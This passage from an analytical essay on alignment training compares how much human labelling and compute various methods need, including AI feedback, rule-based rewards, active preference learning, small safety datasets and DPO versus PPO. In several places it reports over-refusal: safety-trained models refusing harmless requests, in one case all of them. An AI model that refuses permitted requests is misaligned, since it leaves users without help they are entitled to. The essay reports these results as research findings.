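The harmlessness result is a little strange, because the AI judge agreed with the human labels on at most 72% of the harmlessness pairs. If the human labels were correct, more than a quarter of the AI labels were wrong, yet they produced a more harmless model. The most likely explanation is that many of the human labels were wrong, as the 63% agreement at Anthropic suggests, and that a model labels more consistently than a changing group of crowdworkers. But the raters only marked each answer as harmless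 or harmful, so a model that avoided answering more requests would also have scored well.

These figures don't measure an efficiency gain either, because the study doesn't show how many human labels it would take to reach 88%. If the human labels erred in a consistent direction, perhaps no number of them would be enough.

AI labels have their own errors. PaLM 2 often favored an answer because of its position in the prompt, so Lee and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Smaller judges also agreed with people less often. On summaries, agreement fell from 78% for the largest version of PaLM 2 to 63% for the smallest. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of the statistics involved, treats the AI judge as a biased stand-in for human judgement and describes new work on using a small amount of good human data to correct plentiful AI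 labels. Lee and colleagues had earlier mixed the two kinds of label and found no improvement over human labels alone.

### A few hundred labels and a list of rules

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves a lot to the judge. AI companies usually have much more detailed policies on what to refuse and how to phrase the refusal. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, turned a policy of this kind into simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, for example that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The score for an answer is then

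total reward = helpfulness reward + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Nφ_N

The helpfulness reward comes from an ordinary reward model trained on human preferences. Each φ is one of the grader's probabilities or a combination of several, and each w is a weight. Each type of response has only about 20 weights, which a laptop can fit in minutes using answers that a model wrote to be good or bad in known ways.

The method used human labels mainly to tune the grader. OpenAI's researchers labelled 518 answers by hand and adjusted the grader's instructions until its judgments mostly matched their labels. For comparison, they trained a model in the usual way, with human annotators rating four answers to each of about 6,700 requests on a scale from 1 to 7. That makes about 26,800 ratings, roughly 52 times the number of answers labelled for the grader. Researchers then judged the models' answers without knowing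 which model had written them.

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rule-based model has the best combined score, but the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety training, comes second. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, and this test contained four times as many harmless requests as requests that called for a firm refusal. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, the helpfulness-only model avoided unsafe content 69% of the time, compared with 96% for the rule-based model and 99.8% for the model trained with human ratings.

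So the size of the gain depends on the target. The rule-based model used 518 labelled answers and beat the combined score of 91.7 achieved with 26,800 ratings. But it never reached 99.8% safety on the real conversations, so no gain can be calculated for that target.

Mu and colleagues also report results for two amounts of human labels, which is rare in this literature. In a medium-sized model scored by an automatic grader, the full set of human ratings gave a combined score of 85.7, a subset of 518 rated answers gave 81.5, and the rule-based method gave 94.1. The full set had about fifty times as many ratings as the subset but scored only about four points higher. If each further fifty-fold increase added the same amount, matching the rule-based method would take two more increases, or about 70 million human ratings.

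Nobody should take that figure literally, but it suggests that the main problem with the human data was its content. In the first version, the annotators included too few examples of bad refusals, and the resulting model refused every harmless request in the test. The researchers had to add refusals by hand to get a usable baseline. A better-designed set of human ratings might have been much smaller, which would shrink the 52-fold gain.

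### Teaching the model the policy itself

In all of these methods, written rules help produce labels or scores, and the model has to infer the rules from those. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules directly to the company's o-series reasoning models.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then gives the model a request and the relevant part of the safety policy, and the model reasons about the policy and answers. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor results. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so the model learns to recall the policy without being shown it. The same reward model then provides the scores for reinforcement learning.

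People write the policies in this process but don't write or label any answers. The method also needs requests sorted by safety category. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of requests or examples, so we can't compare the method's data use with that of earlier methods.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model both resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. But o1 could also reason at length, which GPT-4o could not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data.

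Researchers outside the large labs soon copied the approach. *STAR-1* (2025) based its rules for eight categories of harm on the published usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. GPT-4o sorted harmful requests into these categories, and DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, was given the matching rules and answered the requests. The project built a training set of about 1,000 examples from the resulting 41,000 combinations of request, category and policy. It therefore needed very little new human writing.

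### Did human labels for harmlessness fall to almost zero?

They did if we count only new human comparisons or ratings used to train the model. The number went from 44,000 to none at Anthropic within a year, and OpenAI's rule-based method used 518 labelled answers, all of them to tune the grader. In the formula for the annual factor, R1 is then zero and the factor is infinite. An infinite gain is a sign that we are counting the wrong thing, since training a harmless model plainly still takes human work:

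- People write the principles. Anthropic's researchers wrote theirs quickly and informally, and said that a wider group should redo them. Mu and colleagues simply assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on a detailed policy, and they didn't count the hours.
- People write harmful requests. Constitutional AI used 42,496 of them, nearly as many as the human harmlessness comparisons it replaced, and the examples for its model-written requests came from people too.
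- People check the judge. Besides OpenAI's 518 labelled answers, Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 existing human comparisons for each task to find the best instructions for their AI judge. Anthropic's researchers wrote 217 difficult comparisons to add to an older test of 221.
- People test the finished model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues collected 8,135 human comparisons of harmlessness for this purpose, about a fifth of the number they had saved in training. They collected another 10,274 for helpfulness.

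Labs spend much more on labels for helpfulness than on labels for safety. At OpenAI, human safety ratings made up only about 1% of the combined safety and helpfulness data for the reward model. Removing nearly all of them therefore cut the total labelling for that model by about 1%, so the 52-fold gain saved the lab little money.

AI has since taken over some work beyond preference labeling. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how AI feedback spread to the evaluation of finished models, and then to rewards based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. But human preference data remains in use, at least in research. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) ran the experiments in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* on standard human preference datasets.

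Label counts also don't show what the work is like. Ziems and colleagues describe safety and moderation workers who spend long periods with toxic or disturbing material, and whose labor often goes unseen. A method that no longer needs people to choose between two answers, but still needs them to think up harmful requests and read the results, may reduce their exposure to this material by less than it reduces the number of labels.

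### Counting the labels behind the judge

An AI judge may have learned from human labels, which papers rarely count. The amount of human data behind the judge varies between studies. In the main version of Constitutional AI, the judge was a base model trained without preference labels, although the assistant that wrote and revised the first answers had learned from human helpfulness labels. Google's judge had learned from instructions and example answers, but not through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's rule-based grader had also learned from example answers. In these studies, the uncounted human work behind the judges consisted mostly of demonstrations.

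Some methods that their authors describe as needing no labels also depend on earlier human work. In *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, Gorbett and Shirazi (2026) reward a model for writing answers to which a second model, Google's Gemma, assigns high probability. A small OLMo model trained this way, without preference labels, won 44% of its contests against a version trained with DPO, counting ties as half a win. Two commercial chatbots judged the contests. Gemma had already been through instruction training, and human work went into developing each of these models.

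In the rule-based study, OpenAI replaced 26,800 human ratings with 518 labelled answers, a 52-fold reduction if only new labels are counted. The grader had also learned from earlier human demonstrations, whose number can be roughly estimated. Mu and colleagues say that safety examples made up about 3% of the combined set of demonstrations in their human baseline. Those examples consisted of one ideal answer for each of 6,700 requests, so the whole set must have held a little over 200,000 demonstrations, nearly all of them for helpfulness. The grader had trained on the helpfulness part, and therefore on about 200,000 human examples.

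The saving then depends on how many of these examples we charge to safety training:

| Share of the grader's examples charged | Human items counted | Saving compared with 26,800 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 518 | 52-fold |
| 1% | 2,518 | 11-fold |
| 10% | 20,518 | 1.3-fold |
| All | 200,518 | 0.13-fold (a loss) |

The saving disappears once the share passes about 13%. The true threshold is probably lower, because the calculation counts a rating and a demonstration as equal, and writing a good answer usually takes longer than rating one.

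The figure of 518 answers may understate the human labelling, because the researchers judged each answer against every relevant statement separately, roughly 13 to 18 statements depending on the type of response. That comes to about 7,600 yes-or-no judgements. The 26,800 ratings are only 3.5 times as many, before adding anything for the grader, though a yes-or-no judgement may well be quicker than a rating.

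In OpenAI's case, almost none of the human labels used earlier to train the grader should count toward the rule-based method's total. The company needed those helpfulness examples anyway, and its human baseline used them too.

AI feedback saves less for a developer who wants to align a small model and doesn't already have a strong one. OpenAI's grader was about the size of GPT-4 and judged the statements correctly 94% of the time. The next smaller grader, trained with about 0.5% of the compute, was right 75% of the time. RLHF with human ratings doesn't need such a grader, so part of the grader's cost should be counted as a cost of AI feedback. Each developer's share is tiny but not zero if thousands of them use the same downloadable model.

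The Rosetta Stone estimate for capabilities leaves out models that learned from a stronger model's answers. To compare alignment fairly with that estimate, we would have to leave out methods that rely on a stronger judge, or count some of the judge's training toward the resources they use. The first option would exclude Lee and colleagues' main experiment and most of the work that followed it. It would keep one of their smaller experiments, in which a model became more helpful by learning from the scores that an exact copy of itself gave to its answers.

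## Can a model learn the same behavior from fewer examples?

AI judges make each label cheaper, but developers can also choose labels and training examples well enough to need fewer of them. The clearest measurement of this reduction comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google DeepMind team used fewer than 20,000 preference labels to match a model it had trained with a simpler form of RLHF on 200,000. The labels came from a simulated rater and covered general preferences, so the result is only indirect evidence about harmlessness.

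### Collecting labels during training

In the simplest form of RLHF, every label compares two answers from the starting model. As training changes the model, it writes different kinds of answers, and the reward model has to score them without having learned from anything similar. Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms:

1. In offline RLHF, the starting model writes two answers to every prompt and raters choose between them. Training begins only when all the labels are in.
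2. Periodic RLHF pauses after every 25,600 labels to train a new reward model and a new language model on everything collected so far. The latest language model then writes the next answers.
3. Online RLHF adjusts both models after every 64 labels, so the answers always come from an up-to-date model.
4. Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, but the algorithm also picks which two answers the rater sees.

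All four turn the reward model's scores into p, the probability that a rater prefers answer Y to answer Y′, with the same formula as InstructGPT's reward model. This prediction then determines how the language model changes:

change = (p − ½) × ∇ ln π(Y) − β × ∇ KL

Here π(Y) is the probability that the model gives answer Y, and ∇ ln π(Y) is the direction to adjust the model's parameters to raise that probability. If the reward model gives Y a 90% chance of beating Y′, the multiplier is +0.4 and Y becomes more likely. The algorithm also processes the pair in reverse, with a multiplier of −0.4, which makes Y′ less likely. KL measures how far the model has moved from a running average of its recent versions, and β sets how strongly the algorithm resists that movement.

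Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive number, ε, to the multiplier, making it (p − ½ + ε). If ε were 0.01, multipliers of +0.4 and −0.4 would become +0.41 and −0.39, so training would encourage answers slightly more than it discouraged them. Slower learning delayed the collapse, and going back to an earlier version of the model avoided it, but both gave worse results than adding ε. Online versions without a reward model also did worse.

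The fourth algorithm needs an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, each with different random starting values, and trains them all on the same labels. Their predictions become similar for pairs whose ranking is clear from the labels and continue to differ for the rest. The language model writes 16 answers to each prompt, which make 120 pairs, and the rater gets the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral".

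### Tenfold in the experiment, a thousandfold by extrapolation

The starting model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. The team used 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, and kept back 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final test. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices simulated the human raters. For each pair of responses, it calculated the probability that one would be preferred over the other, then picked between them at random according to that probability.

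The score was the win rate, the average probability that the simulated rater preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's. Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 to reach. This comparison measures efficiency because it holds the win rate fixed and compares the number of labels.

The paper's figure of 1,000 is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each algorithm's win rate, w, after n labels:

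w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^−b

The constants a and b differ between algorithms. When the team extended the curves, the new algorithm with a million labels matched offline RLHF with a billion. Nobody ran either experiment, and the team had to extend the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels used. For the gain to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, doubling the new algorithm's labels must also have the same effect as multiplying the old one's by about 4.5. That may be true, but small errors in b would change the projected gain enormously. The formula also assumes that both algorithms would approach a 100% win rate with enough labels.

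Even the tenfold gain might be smaller with human raters. The simulated rater follows the same preference formula that the learning algorithm assumes, without the fatigue or changes of mind that affect people. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study agreed with its researchers on only about 63% of pairs. The simulator also graded the final models, so a model that learned to exploit its quirks would have scored well. And the team developed all four algorithms by trial and error, which needed no human labels with a simulated rater but could require many if people had to label every trial.

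The experiment also doesn't account for compute. Generating 16 answers for each comparison takes more compute than generating two, so part of the reduction in labels may come from using more compute.

None of the scores measured harmlessness separately, which is the most important gap for alignment. General preferences reward answers that are correct, clear and useful. In one of the paper's examples, the new model correctly answered a mathematics question that the offline model got wrong. An algorithm that learns such preferences quickly might learn to refuse dangerous requests just as quickly, but researchers would have to test this, because harmful requests are rarer and raters disagree about them more.

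The team also ran all the algorithms in one project, on one base model, so the tenfold gain doesn't directly give an annual rate. If we date offline RLHF to InstructGPT in March 2022 and the new algorithm to March 2026, the gain is a factor of 1.8 a year. But Anthropic was already collecting fresh comparisons in rounds in 2022, and periodic RLHF did much better than offline RLHF in Asghari and colleagues' tests. The annual factor would probably be lower if measured against the best practice of 2022. On the other hand, a 2022 lab would have lacked some of the tuning that the DeepMind team gave its offline baseline.

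### Which pairs are worth a label?

Active learning means choosing what to label in order to learn faster, and it is much older than language models. An earlier paper from the same team, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), also used simulated raters but trained only the reward model. An unchanged language model wrote 100 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best. Active selection of pairs reached high win rates with far fewer labels than random selection. Asghari and colleagues put the gains from earlier active methods at 2 to 5 times, on a narrower range of prompts than their own.

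Researchers still disagree about which pairs to choose. In *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025) borrowed the pairing system of chess tournaments and favored pairs whose outcome was closest to 50:50. In their simulation of 100 items with hidden scores, random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to outperform their method with fewer than 2,500. This is a sevenfold reduction, but they trained no language model, and ranking 100 fixed items is much simpler than training a model to answer new requests.

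A 50:50 pair can also be useless. "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." are an even match, and no number of labels would reveal an important difference between them. Asghari and colleagues' method avoids such pairs because its 100 networks all predict an even match. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instead favored pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, since these give the language model a clear example to learn from. Their method matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) derives a guarantee on how many labels a selection method needs for a particular problem.

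Another way to save labels is to use a few of them to predict the rest. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used 500 labelled pairs to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a language model's internal activity. They then used the probe to label 50,000 more pairs. They describe the resulting models as competitive, in most settings, with models trained on 50 to 100 times as many real labels.

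That claim looks too strong. It depends partly on results from a training method called IPO. On two of the three datasets, IPO models trained on the probe's labels did worse than those trained on random labels at all five sizes tested. If random labels do better, then beating real labels is weak evidence that the probe's labels are good. The results with DPO are easier to interpret. Galatolo and Beloucif trained each model on 500, 1,000, 2,500 and 5,000 real labels, and four of the five models overtook their probe-trained counterparts somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500. The probe therefore made 500 labels about as useful as two to five times as many, which is in line with the earlier active methods.

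### Google's few hundred expert labels

Google Research's *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes training a model to sort advertisements, first with about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers and then with 250 to 450 from experts. The experts worked in five or six rounds and concentrated on cases near the boundary between the categories, where the model struggled. A model with 3.25 billion parameters agreed with the experts 55–65% better when trained on their labels than when trained on the crowdworkers' labels.

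In this experiment, the number of labels fell by a factor of about 220 to 400. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title is the largest that Google reports from its production systems. The experiment changed both who gave the labels and which examples they labeled, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. Expert labels also cost more. If an expert label took ten times as long as a crowd label, the saving in labor would be 22- to 40-fold.

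An experiment on classifying advertisements is only indirect evidence about aligning an assistant. The classifier gives one of a few possible answers to a single question, so people can find its uncertain cases and label them. An assistant writes long answers to requests on any subject, and it has to stay useful while refusing some requests, including disguised ones. The experiment is more relevant to the classifiers that labs use in safety work, such as filters for dangerous requests or the grader that OpenAI tuned with 518 labelled answers.

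### A thousand good examples

Another line of research reduces the number of demonstrations, the example answers that a model learns to imitate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) popularized this approach with *LIMA*, in which they trained Meta's 65-billion-parameter Llama on exactly 1,000 prompts and answers, without preference labels or reinforcement learning. Three-quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest.

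Crowdworkers rated LIMA's answers at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also beat a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples. In tests with a smaller Llama, using up to 16 times as many training examples did not improve the model's answers, while filtering poor answers out of the training set raised their rating by half a point on a six-point scale. Zhou and colleagues concluded that a model learns nearly everything in pretraining and that alignment mostly teaches it a style.

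LIMA was much weaker evidence that a model can learn harmlessness from few examples. Only 13 of its 1,000 training examples showed a refusal. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that were plainly malicious. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledged that the model was less robust than commercial ones and that good examples took a lot of mental effort to write.

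Win rates can mislead as well. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 mathematics problems. On school mathematics questions, GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers, although many of them were wrong.

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions. Each safety example paired a harmful question from Anthropic's red-teaming data with a safe response written by GPT-3.5. Adding 100 examples made harmful answers less common, and adding 500 to 1,000 made them much less common. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

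With 2,000 examples, however, the model wrongly refused or objected to more than half of 50 harmless prompts that resembled dangerous ones, such as questions about killing weeds. So a larger safety dataset made the model worse on one of the two measures that define the target. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests, not jailbreaks, and didn't know whether bigger models would need more or fewer examples.

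### The small datasets of 2026

Later researchers have tried to avoid the side effects while still using few examples. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) reduced the data furthest, to 66 statements about personality, none of which mentioned a harmful request. The model learned to agree with 45 of them, such as "I choose words with care", and to disagree with the other 21, which expressed traits like malice.

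The method builds on latent adversarial training, in which an algorithm disturbs the model's internal activity in the way most likely to spoil its answer, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. The usual version uses about 150,000 ordinary examples and up to 4,500 harmful ones. On Llama 3, the 66 statements worked almost as well against most attacks. One automated attack's success rate fell from 27% to zero and another's from 26% to 6%, the same as with the large dataset. The model also kept most of its mathematical ability, scoring 74% on a school mathematics test, compared with 75% before training and 46% with the older method.

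The statements were much less effective on Llama 2. They reduced the first attack's success rate only from 40% to 34%, while the older method reduced it to zero. On a difficult set of harmless requests that look harmful, the new method's Llama 3 model refused 97.3%, only slightly better than the older method's 99.6%. Meta had already given both Llama models safety training, so the 66 statements improved existing alignment rather than replacing it.

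Training on few examples can still do a lot of damage to a model's abilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 examples were enough to make a reasoning model start refusing harmful requests. But training a 7-billion-parameter model on STAR-1, the set of about 1,000 examples based on published usage policies, lowered its average reasoning score from 57.8% to 40.7%. Training it on a set of short, direct refusals instead lowered the score to 18.5%. Both sets raised the model's safety score from 38% to more than 98%.

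Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from training the model on text written by other models, so they first had the model rewrite the examples in its own words. With the rewritten direct refusals, its reasoning score fell only to 48.7%, while its safety score stayed at 96%. The rewriting removed most of the alignment tax. It used more computation but no more examples, so counting examples would not capture this improvement.

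Some methods reduce the amount of training but, unlike active learning, not the amount of labelling. *DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) kept only 5% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It looks for words that appear more often in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and keeps the examples the model seems to have most to learn from. Training on these examples with an extra signal based on the same words raised DPO's harmlessness score from 59.5 to 65.4 on one version of the data but lowered it from 74.2 to 71.5 on another. The selection needs all the labels first, because it has to use which answers people preferred.

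Selecting data can also change a model's behavior in unintended ways. *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (2026) warns that selection can cause hidden losses of safety. A subset can instead seem to make a model safer only because the model refuses more requests of every kind. *DOG-DPO* (2026), which selects small sets of preference pairs for safety training, includes tests on harmless prompts and general knowledge to rule this out.

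*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses over-refusal in its training data. Its dataset, Less is Safer, has 2,400 examples. Half are harmful requests chosen with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can often name, such as one for biological weapons. An algorithm repeatedly picked the request that added the most new safety features per word. The other half are harmless requests that language models rewrote until a safety filter flagged them as dangerous.

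The table shows their results for a Llama 3.1 model, including those for random subsets of two older datasets. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the share of safe answers and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

| Training data | Examples | Unsafe answers | Harmless requests refused | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% | 82.3 |
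| TRIDENT-Edge | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% | 67.0 |
| TRIDENT-Edge, random subset | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% | 64.3 |
| WildJailbreak | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% | 79.4 |
| WildJailbreak, random subset | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% | 71.5 |

On the combined score, Less is Safer beat WildJailbreak with about 109 times fewer examples, and training took 0.99 GPU-hours (hours on one specialized chip) instead of 289. But its model gave more than twice as many unsafe answers as one trained on TRIDENT-Edge, so no gain can be calculated for a target of 2%. A random eighth of TRIDENT-Edge's 19,000 examples also worked nearly as well as the full set, so a comparison with the full set would exaggerate how many examples Less is Safer saves.

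These datasets can therefore give almost any annual factor, depending on the starting point. WildJailbreak dates from 2024, and a 109-fold reduction by late 2026 is roughly a factor of 7 a year. If we start instead from the 500 to 1,000 examples that Bianchi and colleagues needed in 2023, the number of examples has risen and the factor is below 1. The 2026 dataset also has to meet a harder target, because Li and colleagues test for jailbreaks and use more demanding checks for over-refusal. A real annual factor would require training the same base model on the 2023 and 2026 examples and scoring both resulting models on the same tests, which nobody has done.

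## How much compute does alignment training take, and did DPO reduce it?

Smaller datasets also take less compute to train on, but alignment training took little compute to begin with. OpenAI's alignment training for InstructGPT used less than 2% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. DPO probably cuts the compute for learning from preferences by a factor of two to ten. Whether that is an efficiency gain depends on the safety target, because models trained with DPO are as safe as those trained with the older method in some experiments but much less safe in others.

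### Less than 2% of pretraining

Ouyang and colleagues report their compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a full day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations.

| Stage (175-billion-parameter model) | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 60 | 1.6% |

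The two alignment stages together took 1.8% as much compute as pretraining GPT-3. The table covers only the final runs, but Ouyang and colleagues say that their experiments and data collection also cost a fraction of what was spent to train GPT-3.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gives an outside estimate of about 0.1% for supervised fine-tuning, in line with OpenAI's figure, but only about 0.2% for the preference stage. OpenAI's larger figure for the preference stage is for a version of InstructGPT that kept training on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning, which may explain much of the gap.

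This small amount of training had a large effect. OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many. But because alignment training used so little compute, a more efficient method could save only a little. Even a method that needed no compute would have reduced the total used to train InstructGPT, including pretraining, by less than 2%.

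Reinforcement learning now takes much more compute. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that training leading reasoning models takes millions of GPU-hours. They also cite OpenAI's report that it used ten times more compute for reinforcement learning in developing o3. Much of this training teaches models to solve math and coding problems whose answers a program can check. We don't know how much goes to harmlessness or honesty, so we can't update the 1.8% figure for today's models.

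### How DPO removes the reward model

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the algorithm that shifted InstructGPT towards high-scoring answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) showed that a developer can pursue the same goal without a reward model and without generating text from the model during training. The derivation has five steps.

1. RLHF looks for the model π that maximizes

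   average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. The reference model, π_ref, is the fine-tuned model that training starts from. The KL term is RLHF's penalty for drifting from π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty.

2. This problem has an exact solution:

   π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a number that grows with the answer's score. Dividing by Z(x) makes the results add up to 1. Suppose the reference model gives only two answers, each half the time, and one scores a point higher. The best model gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time if β is 1, and 88% if β is 0.5. Nobody can use this formula directly with real language models, because calculating Z(x) requires a sum over every possible answer.

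3. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the score in terms of the model:

   r(x, y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

4. In the preference formula behind InstructGPT's reward model, the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. Both answers have the same prompt, so they have the same Z(x), and it cancels out.

5. This leaves a loss that the language model can learn from directly:

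   loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β ln(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)))

   Here y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the difference into a probability.

When training begins, π and π_ref are the same, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, raising the prediction to 73% requires making the preferred answer about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one. For a 200-token answer, that means raising the probability of each token by only about 5%.

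Training also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

### Counting models and operations

PPO normally keeps four models in memory: the language model, the reward model, the reference model and a critic. The critic predicts the final score from an unfinished answer, which makes the training updates less noisy. Training changes only the language model and the critic. DPO needs only the language model and the reference model.

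In a common setup, a model takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter during training and 2 bytes when frozen. If all the models have 7 billion parameters, PPO needs about 252 gigabytes and DPO about 126, not counting intermediate results. Some later methods also keep fewer models in memory than PPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists two models for GRPO, which drops the critic and compares several answers to the same prompt, and one for ORPO, which doesn't need a reference model.

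The saving in operations is less obvious. Running a model with N parameters over L tokens takes about 2NL operations, and training it on those tokens takes about 6NL. *Neural Thickets* (2026) uses these rules to estimate that PPO takes 14NL per answer, not counting the operations needed to generate and score the answer. Including those brings the total to 18NL.

| Work for one prompt | PPO, one answer | DPO, one pair |
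|---|---|---|
| Writing the answer | 2NL | none |
| Scoring it with the reward model | 2NL | none |
| Running the reference model | 2NL | 4NL |
| Training the critic | 6NL | none |
| Training the language model | 6NL | 12NL |
| Total | 18NL | 16NL |

DPO uses nearly as much compute per prompt as PPO because it has to process two answers instead of one. It saves more by not needing a separate reward model, which takes another 12NL per pair to train and brings PPO's total to 30NL. PPO may also use each prompt several times. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used 256,000 answers to 31,000 prompts, or about eight per prompt. At that rate, PPO needs 156NL, almost ten times as much as DPO.

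Suppose a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model for one pass over 60,000 preference pairs, and each prompt plus one answer totals 500 tokens. DPO takes about 3.4 × 10^18 operations. PPO takes 6.3 × 10^18 with one answer per prompt and 3.3 × 10^19 with eight. Pretraining the same model on 2 trillion tokens takes 8.4 × 10^22 operations, so the largest of the three alignment figures is 0.04% of pretraining.

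Reported training times roughly fit this count. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026), three passes through the data on one chip took an estimated 11.0 hours with supervised fine-tuning and 32.6 hours with DPO. The ratio is 3.0, compared with a predicted 2.7 (16NL against 6NL). PPO can take longer than its operation count predicts because the model generates answers one token at a time, which leaves much of the hardware idle. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026) reports 2.0 GPU-hours for DPO on 10,000 examples and 6.5 for REINFORCE++, a simpler reinforcement learning method than PPO.

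### Does DPO reach the same level of safety?

A method that uses less compute is more efficient only if it reaches the same target. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models with up to 6 billion parameters and found it at least as good as PPO. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. But their PPO baseline for dialogue was weak. They used a publicly available PPO model and could not get it to outperform Pythia-2.8B, a small base model. They also didn't score harmlessness separately.

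The comparison between DPO and PPO looked different after other researchers tuned PPO. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) used larger batches and two other adjustments. They trained Llama 2 7B on about 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for safety and helpfulness, then scored its answers with two models made for that dataset. A helpfulness score of zero matches Beaver, an assistant released by the dataset's creators.

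| Training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| DPO in four rounds, with new answers each time | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

DPO on the original preference pairs moved the model less than a quarter of the way to PPO's safety level. It came close only after extra fine-tuning and heavy filtering, and by then the model was much less helpful. Repeating DPO with new answers closed the safety gap by the second round, but the model had to generate those answers and a reward model had to label them, which are the steps DPO was supposed to remove.

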